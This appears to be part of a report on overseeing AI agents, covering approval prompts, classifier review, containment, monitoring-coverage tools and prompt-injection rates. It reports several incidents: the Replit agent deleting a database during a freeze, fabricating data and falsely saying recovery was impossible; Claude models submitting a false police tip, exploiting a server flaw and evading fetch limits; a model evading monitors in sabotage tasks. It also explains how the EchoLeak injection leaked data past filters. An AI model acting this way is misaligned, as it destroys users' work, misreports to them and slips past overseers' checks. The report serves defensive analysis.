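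There is better evidence for giving people more information, but it takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the best screen than with the simplest one. For a manager who approves 100 payments a day, that adds roughly 28 minutes. Participants also rated the work as much more demanding and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* advises managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it. Otherwise, hurried approvers may skip the added detail.

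### Approving in batches

Batching replaces many prompts with one decision about a group of actions or a plan. Claude Code users push back on 39% of plans, which is encouraging, but none of the three experiments tested batches. The closest evidence suggests that batches might help when people need to compare requests. For example, a person who sees 20 payments side by side could notice that two invoices have the same number, which is hard to spot when the requests arrive separately.

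The drawback is that one careless click now releases 20 payments. A plan also can't include details that the agent discovers later. Anthropic describes a user who asked its agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Approving the general plan didn't settle which branches the agent could delete. A safer system would ask the user to approve the plan, then show the exact list of branches before deleting any.

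### A second approver

Requiring two people to agree is a familiar control in finance. None of these experiments tested pairs, but Hossain and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. With the simplest screen, one reviewer approved 55% of unsafe requests. If two reviewers made independent mistakes and either could refuse, both would approve about 30%:

**0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30**

This is close to the 32.5% that a single reviewer approved with the full log. The two decisions together would take about 33 seconds of staff time, versus 39 seconds for one decision with the log. The pair would approve about 84% of safe requests, slightly fewer than the single reviewer's 87.5%.

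The pair would do worse than this estimate because the simple screen hides the same facts from both. Each may also assume that the other has checked, and signed approvals can prove only that both keys were used, not that both people reviewed the request. A second approver is more useful if they have different information. A purchasing clerk, for example, may know whether the goods arrived.

### Review by another model

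Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it. For riskier actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns control to a person.

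In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the full classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

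The August test compared people with the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every permission prompt. Human review adds more when the reviewer can see information that is unavailable to the classifier.

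Other evidence in the August report is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. A more demanding test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used artificial attacks designed to defeat the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

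Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI similarly says that a review model can recommend escalation but must never be the only protection against effects "that must not occur automatically".

Fixed software can do some of this reviewing without a model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's instructions. In tests with two small models, it cut completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 runs each. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But the monitor needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked anything uncertain, the share of legitimate tasks completed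 fell to 76.7%.

### Containment in place of approval

Containment limits what an agent can reach, so fewer of its actions need approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in the folders it is working on and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, though it gives no sample size. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could send out secret keys, and one with free access to files could get around the network limit.

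Containment also works where the approver lacks the knowledge to judge a request. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explained why Cowork, its agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Most office workers can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve one would add little protection.

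A sandbox can even stop harm that the user has unknowingly requested. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task with a hidden step that sent login details to an outside server. The agent carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, checking whether the agent's actions matched the user's wishes would have revealed nothing unusual. A sandbox that kept the agent away from the login details, or blocked the outside server, would have prevented the theft.

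The limits have to account for what the agent can do at each permitted destination. Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's servers to function, so its network rules allowed those connections. Hidden instructions in a file made the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the user's own session credentials.

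Isolation also has ongoing drawbacks. A company must configure it for each new tool, and a virtual machine takes time to start. Isolation also hides the agent's activity from the security software many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

For a coding agent, containment can replace most approvals because much of the work stays inside one folder and developers can undo it. The payment agent's main job, however, is to send money out of the company. A sandbox could stop it from contacting any server except the bank's, and the bank could refuse payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list. Neither limit would stop the agent from paying an approved account for an invoice the company doesn't owe.

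## Three incidents checked against the lists

Experiments with permission prompts measure how well people review an agent's requests, but in a real incident the agent may not make a request. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database on the software platform Replit, and researchers showed that an email could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

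OWASP published its Top 10 for agents, and the six agencies published their guidance, after the two 2025 incidents were public. OWASP and the agencies could therefore write with such cases in mind, so a good match is weak evidence that the lists anticipate new failures.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs an online service where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent could change both the app's code and the live production database, which held the real records.

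After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should make no more changes. He returned to find the database erased, according to a report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent had also fabricated reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to SFist (2025).

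The agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text. Lemkin's instructions are a better guide. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) says that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist quotes a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

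Lemkin had asked for both a freeze and human approval, but both existed only as instructions in the text the model received. No software blocked the deletion when the agent went ahead. A user in this position could truthfully answer on a yes/no questionnaire that the agent had to ask before making changes. Trying a deletion on a copy of the system during a freeze would have shown that it could go ahead without approval.

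Replit's software could have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's write access to the database until Lemkin lifted it. The deletion would then have failed regardless of what the model wrote. Kaptein and colleagues draw this distinction in theory between instructing a model and enforcing a limit, and here it determined whether the agent could delete the records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit's fixes included separating databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. If the agent works on a development copy, its mistakes can't reach the real records. But separation doesn't enforce a code freeze, and Masad acknowledged that the agent's changes during the freeze were also a problem.

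The lasting harm was small because Replit recovered the data. Masad said the company had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. But Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it said the deletion couldn't be undone, and that false statement could have kept him from using the recovery control. OWASP's advice about people who trust an agent too much applies here even though nobody was attacking the system.

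The missing controls were well known. Even at its lowest level, OWASP's verification standard requires an approval gate for actions such as destructive deletions, and the six agencies name the deletion of critical records as an action that needs approval. Least privilege would have kept the agent away from production data. AIUC-1, however, treats human approval of sensitive operations as supplemental, so a similar agent could have met that part of the standard without a gate. The standard's required limits on tool calls might still have stopped the deletion if the vendor had set them with databases in mind.

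### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers a user's questions by searching their emails, files and chats for relevant material. Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The company reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings that June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers.

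The attack began with an email to an employee of the target company. It contained instructions for the model, worded to look like ordinary advice to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The instructions then led the model to put details from those documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as it would load a picture, which sent the details to the attacker.

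People often call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee only had to use Copilot in the normal way, and would have seen no prompt to make a decision.

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and no public report has shown an attacker using it. Aim Security had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical.

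Unlike Replit, Microsoft enforced limits on Copilot. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from answers, and another rule restricted which sites the page could load content from. The researchers bypassed all three. An assessor who checked only that these limits existed and that they ran outside the model would have passed Copilot.

There was no approval step, and it is hard to say where one would have gone. The data left when the employee's software displayed the model's answer, without the model making a tool call to send it. The approval gate in OWASP's verification standard covers external notifications, but the model sent none.

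The six agencies come closer, since they ask for approval checkpoints on data leaving the network. Applied literally, their advice would have employees approve every picture that an answer loads, based on long web addresses they have no good way to judge. It would be far better if the software didn't load outside content automatically, except from sites that can't pass data on to a stranger. That exception needs care, as the attack on Anthropic's Cowork through a permitted server also showed.

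EchoLeak also shows how easily a team could misapply Meta's Rule of Two. A team that listed Copilot's tools for this task would have found only two of the three properties, because Copilot read untrusted email and had access to private data but had no tool for sending messages. It also had the third property, because data could leave through the display of its answers. Anyone applying the rule has to count every route by which data can leave.

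The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications already included this danger, with an example of a model that leaks a private conversation through an image link. The later agentic list covers the same kind of attack under ASI01. Copilot's developers would have gained more from the image-link example than from any item on human approval.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour:

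- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

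The best-known case fits that description less well. Anthropic had asked a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

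Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists the limits in the model's instructions. They banned signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Unlike Lemkin's agent, which ignored a clear instruction, this model did something its instructions didn't explicitly prohibit. The ban on destructive submissions could cover a false murder tip, but it is a weak limit because it depends on the model reading "destructive" that way.

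Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say the company told them on October 7, while a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". By the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notification, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. Reading the logs sooner could have saved more than two months, while faster notification would have saved about a week.

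The practical harm was slight, partly by luck. The police found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If the spam filter had let it through, a detective might have spent time on an invented witness. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact", and what the police found supports this for the tip. Outsiders can't check most of the other cases because Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

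### Anthropic's response

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It said it was changing its training to make these actions less likely, but acknowledged that training alone isn't yet sufficient.

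Cutting off the internet is the most convincing of these measures, because an agent with no connection can't submit a form, no matter how it interprets its instructions. It is also the hardest to adopt elsewhere, because a test can often run on saved copies of websites, but an agent that books travel or pays suppliers needs internet access.

Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested on them. This is a sensible first test but a weak one, since the developers already knew what the tools had to catch. A better test would use actions the developers hadn't seen, because safeguards built to catch some actions can miss others. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a tool call, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.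 The classifier might well have let the false tip through, because the model was supposed to be online and didn't escape from anything.

Clearer instructions would have helped too. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic wants several layers of defence. The police form incident supports that approach, because the instructions forbade five kinds of action and the model took a sixth kind that they didn't cover.

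### Checking Claude's actions against the lists

OWASP's verification standard comes closest to including the control that was missing in the police tip incident. Its approval gate covers external notifications, which could reasonably include a message to the police. In its notice about the gym-booking assistant, the Australian Signals Directorate also asked for approval when an agent deals with third-party services. But both documents are written mainly for agents in use, and a developer might not think to apply them to a test. A certificate such as AIUC-1 covers the agent that the vendor submits, so it wouldn't normally cover the vendor's own experiments either.

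The cases of persistence are harder for the lists to address. Bot Mutiny describes one in which a model couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw on the university's server. In another, a model working on a researcher's statistics project took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Both actions served the assigned task, so an alignment control that checks only whether an action advances the task would have approved them. The control also has to check whether the agent may use those means, which requires either written rules or a classifier that can infer them.

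In the link-shortening cases, the fetch tool enforced a limit on what the model could do, and the model found a route that the limit didn't cover. The EchoLeak researchers exploited the same weakness, but no attacker was involved here. The six agencies address this problem directly by recommending regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards.

The lists cover delay least well of any part of the incident. They give plenty of guidance on what to log and when to raise an alert, but much less on how soon a person must review actions that raised no alert. A company with perfect logs could still let 72 days pass before anyone read them.

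### Approval, containment or monitoring

| | Replit | EchoLeak | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in place | A freeze and a request for approval, both only instructions | Classifier, link filter and loading restrictions, all enforced | Instructions that didn't mention forms |
| Who found the problem | The user | Outside researchers | The developer, after 72 days |
| Known harm | Temporary loss of a database | None | A false police record, marked as spam |
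| Would an approval gate have helped? | Yes, very probably | No, because there was no tool call to hold | Yes for a single form, less surely in a large automated test |
| Most reliable remedy | No write access to production data | No automatic loading of outside content | No ability to submit forms on live sites |

An approval gate would have helped most in the Replit incident. Lemkin was working with the agent and knew he had declared a freeze, so he would have had good reason to refuse a request to delete the database, as long as the request made its effect clear.

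A gate would also have stopped the false tip, an invented sighting, if a sensible reviewer had read it. But Anthropic's test ran automatically on random pages, and reviewers who had to approve every form might soon have clicked through them, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. Blocking form submissions would have been more dependable, but it would also have prevented some harmless tasks, because many websites use forms for searches.

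Human approval would probably have done little in the university case, because the reviewer would have seen a technical command sent to a server that the task involved and would have had to recognise it as an attack. A list of permitted addresses might not have helped either, because the agent had a legitimate reason to contact that university. Monitoring the commands themselves, with the power to block them, looks like the best remedy available.

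In every column of the table, the most reliable remedy removes an ability that the task didn't need. Lemkin's agent could have built the app without write access to real records, Copilot could have answered questions without loading external images, and a model could have practised on copies of web pages. This supports putting containment first for such agents. A company whose agent has to send payments can't remove that ability, so it must rely more on approval.

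### What three cases can't show about frequency

These cases show that particular failures can happen, but not how often agents delete databases or file false reports, because the cases aren't a random sample of what agents do. They became public because Lemkin posted about his loss to a large audience, Aim Security publishes flaws as part of its business, and Anthropic chose to release a report. A small firm that loses a database may restore it and tell nobody.

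Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the White House now requires disclosure. Part of any increase in published incidents next year may therefore also come from companies reporting what they used to keep private.

Even a developer with complete records has trouble stating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of model runs) led to three of them, and Anthropic found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

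Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate some 2,500 times lower. The two rates measure different things. The first search covered security tests where Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, while the larger scan deliberately included many other runs. To judge how risky a particular agent is, a buyer would need a rate for agents with similar tools, access and tasks.

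The larger scan also looked for break-ins. Anthropic published it on September 9 and found the false police tip 19 days later, so the scan's reassuring result on break-ins did not rule out failures like the false tip.

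## Measuring whether controls cover what agents do

Researchers have started to look for gaps in companies' controls before an incident exposes them. They compare what an agent can do with what its controls check.

### How guardscope defines coverage

Suppose a company puts a gateway between the payment agent and its tools to check each tool call against company policy. An assessor could then tick the box for policy enforcement, even though the gateway can check only the actions that pass through it and agents can often act by other routes. In November, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presented a publicly available tool that measures which actions a control reaches.

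The tool gives each action one of three results. An action is "checked" if it passes a point where the control can test it, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a network filter. It is "bypassed" if it takes effect without being checked or blocked. Coverage therefore means only that a control had the chance to decide, even if it decided wrongly.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes, or action paths, by which a model's decision can take effect. These include a tool call sent over the web to a tool server, a tool that runs as a local program, a network connection the agent's code opens directly, a background process that keeps running after the tool call has ended, and a job the agent adds to the computer's scheduler. The researchers drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's, and nobody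 has shown that the list is complete.

They then worked out which paths a control can check from each of eight placements. The last is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and networks.

| Where the control sits | Paths always checked | Paths blocked by other means | Paths covered only in some set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
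| Gateway for web-based tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same again, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The scaffolding's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the scaffolding | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

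If the payment tool is a web service, even the simplest gateway receives every payment request. If a developer later replaces the tool with a program on the agent's own computer, the gateway receives none of the requests, although the company's payment policy hasn't changed.

A control in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each one. It can detect that a program connected to the bank, but not which tool made the connection or the amount of the payment, so it can't apply a rule that payments above $5,000 need approval.

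A company is better protected with both permission checks in the scaffolding and a gateway with network blocking than with either alone. The permission checks cover programs that the agent starts, which a gateway misses, and the gateway stops direct connections that the permission checks miss. Five paths, including background processes and scheduled jobs, still escape every placement above the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues conclude from this that combining those placements adds information but no coverage. Their conclusion is true of the five paths, but their own analysis of permission checks and gateways contradicts it as a general claim.

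### What the guardscope tests found

The tool first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through real agent software without using a language model, so every run contains the same actions. Before measuring, the tool sends one action that the policy forbids, and continues only if the control blocks it and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would wrongly appear to have been bypassed.

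A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel during the run. guardscope compares this record with the control's log and reports "bypassed" if an action took effect without the control evaluating it. When the log contains a refusal, it also checks that the refused action left no trace in the kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues tested two agent systems, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls were Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gateway called agentgateway, Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. They tested Pi in all eight designs but OpenClaw only with the simplest gateway, where its results matched Pi's.

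Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct actions, such as writing a file, starting a program or opening a network connection. With Pi's permission checks and Microsoft's gateway both in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls but none of the direct actions, all of which took effect. ActPlane checked seven of the eight direct actions and blocked one of them, but missed every tool call. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers.

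The researchers say the runs confirmed their predictions. This overstates the result for ActPlane, because the 13 paths in the table include the tool calls it missed. They treat 13 as the most a kernel control could cover if it monitored every relevant operation, so a buyer should ask for measured results rather than rely on where a product sits in the system. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions the researchers tried, so some companies may find it hard to install.

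The runs covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis. Replaying scripted actions also can't show how often a real agent would take an unchecked path. For the payment agent, which can't write code, several of the paths may never matter.

A control with full coverage may still be ineffective. For example, a gateway that received every payment request and approved them all would have perfect coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, both internally and among customers. But when OpenAI's researchers told the model to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

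### What developers disclose about their agents

Running guardscope requires access to the system, which most buyers don't have, so they depend largely on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews public information about 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. The sample consists of 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. It excludes agents built for a single field, such as specialised payment agents.

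| Subject | What the developers disclose |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | 9 agents have no documented guardrails; 9 have a documented sandbox or virtual machine; 7 have documented defences against prompt injection |
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Stopping | 20 agents have a documented way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously have none |
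| Internal safety tests | Developers disclose no results for 25 agents |
| Outside testing | Developers document it for 3 agents; the researchers found no information for 23 |

The AI Agent Index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries are empty. Only Claude Code has information in all eight. According to the index's *Further Details*, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just its model, for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

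Approval requirements differ widely between products. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds on its own once the user has started it. In HubSpot's Breeze, approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, so two companies using Breeze could have very different levels of oversight.

An entry of "None found" doesn't prove that a control is missing, because Staufer and colleagues used it whenever they found no public information. They wrote "None" only when they confirmed that something was absent. They read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but ran no tests. A developer may keep its test results private or publish them in a language the team didn't cover. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

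A documented control may also fail in use. HubSpot says an outside company ran a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results. Readers therefore can't tell whether the testers tried to bypass the approval step. If a vendor has published nothing about a control, a buyer should ask for evidence and treat the control as absent if the vendor can't supply any. The entries are also nearly a year old, so the buyer should check them against current documentation.

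### LatticeFlow's automated check for approval gates

LatticeFlow's check for approval gates, which it uses for several of OWASP's risks, works from a description of the agent. LatticeFlow's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions* sets out the procedure. The operator describes the agent's tools and any approval steps, or on some platforms LatticeFlow's software retrieves this information automatically. The operator also lists the actions it considers high-risk. A language model then judges whether the description defines an approval gate for each listed action. The score is:

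**listed actions with a gate / all listed actions**

Suppose the payment agent needs approval for payments but not for emails to suppliers. If the company lists both actions, the agent scores 0.5. If the company removes emails from the list, the agent scores 1.0, although the agent itself has not changed.

The judge may comment on a dangerous action that the operator left out, but the comment doesn't affect the score. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, a financial assistant can permanently close a customer's account without approval and still scores 1.0, because the operator listed only wire transfers. In another example, one of the two listed actions has a gate, so the formula gives 0.5, but LatticeFlow shows 0.0, apparently in error.

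A more serious weakness is that the judge assesses only a written description. A description that includes "requires manager approval" can earn full marks whether the payment software enforces the rule or the prompt merely mentions it. Lemkin's instructions to the Replit agent also required permission before changes, and a description based on them might have passed. The check can't detect whether the agent has another way to reach the bank, whether it could forge an approval, or whether managers read what they approve. The judge may also misread the description, and LatticeFlow gives no error rate for the judge.

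A low score is more informative than a high one. If the operator's own description mentions no gate for payments, there probably isn't one, and the team can fix this before building anything. After a high score, the team should still test the running system, for example by altering a payment after approval.

LatticeFlow sells assessments and the platform that runs this check, so it benefits if customers treat the score as assurance. The same conflict of interest affects advice on what to measure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and auditing protocols seventh. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The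 ranking could still be right, but the conflict is a reason to want audit methods that outsiders can repeat.

### How often prompt injection still succeeds

Several AI developers directly measure how often prompt injection succeeds and now report the results in their system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. The success rates depend heavily on the task, the number of attempts and whether the product's extra safeguards are on.

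Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the clearest 2026 figure for how often attacks succeed with safeguards on. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, compared with 78.6% without safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

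Later models did much better on other tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%.

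| Model | Test | Safeguards | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer, by the 200th attempt | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer, by the 200th attempt | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | Unclear | 2.0% |
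| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's automated attacks in outside content, average per query | Unclear | 0.21% |

These rows don't form a ranking. OpenAI's figure is an average per query, while Gray Swan's counts a case as a failure if any of 15 attempts works. The difference matters because an attacker can keep sending invoices. If every attack on the payment agent had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is:

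**1 − 0.9979²⁰⁰ ≈ 34%**

Real attack attempts aren't independent. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries, but the success rate after 200 was only 78.6%, apparently because some test cases resisted every attempt. The 34% may therefore be too high for an attacker who repeats similar messages, but too low for one who learns from each failure.

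Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for ElevenLabs' tests. This assumes the scenarios are independent and representative.

The payment agent's owner should look at attacks that arrive through tools, because the agent receives its invoices through them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed directly into the chat. OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on direct attacks was even better, at 99.99%, but it is much less relevant to this agent.

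The large improvement during 2026 makes a successful attack on any one invoice unlikely. It doesn't justify removing the limits on payments, because the loss from one successful attack could exceed what the attacker spends on hundreds of failed ones.

### When every step is permitted

Most of these measurements assess actions one at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that some violations exist only in a sequence of actions. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $5,000. A supplier sends an invoice for $12,000 and asks for three instalments, and the payment agent sends $4,000 three times. Each payment goes to a known supplier and is below the limit, so a gate that tests single payments lets all three through, and the company pays $12,000 without anyone's approval.

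The proposed remedy is a policy engine outside the agent that checks each action, before it is taken, against what has already happened. A policy can use up to four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and a record shared by all the company's agents. The shared record is necessary if the payment agent sends the three instalments in separate runs, because no single run's history would include all three.

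Each policy returns a number *π* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate it. The engine combines the numbers into one score:

**v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)**

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action through, pauses it for a change or a person's approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

One policy in the paper is meant to stop data leaks. It scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. If supplier bank details rate 6 out of 10 for sensitivity, an email the agent sends to a supplier after reading them scores 0.6. Another policy limits the length of a run and might return 0.2 after 10 of 50 permitted steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2), or 0.68.

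In this example, the leak policy depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. Since the payment agent looks up supplier records for nearly every invoice, a harmless request to resend a missing page would get the same 0.6 as an email that leaks bank details. With a low threshold, managers would receive constant approval requests, and experience with coding agents suggests that they would stop reading them. The policy would rarely stop anything if the company set a high threshold.

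The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, so two policies that react to the same fact count it twice. Many small scores can also combine into a large one. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and recommend running new policies in log-only mode before enforcing them.

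Hossain and colleagues' file-tracking monitor worked, which supports the basic idea. It follows the data, so it should raise fewer false alarms than a policy based only on what the agent has read.

Kaptein and colleagues expect the engine to add little time compared with running the language model. It can keep a short summary of each task, such as the number of steps and whether anyone has approved them, instead of reviewing the full history every time. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it. The larger burden will probably be on staff, who have to label data by sensitivity, write the policies and test how they interact. To turn the scores into reliable probabilities, the company would also need records of many past runs in which people had marked the real violations, and these don't yet exist on the necessary scale.

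The engine also creates risks. If it fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run without checks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever regulation requires the protection. The engine's records also contain much of the sensitive information it is supposed to protect. Like a gateway, it can test only the actions that reach it.

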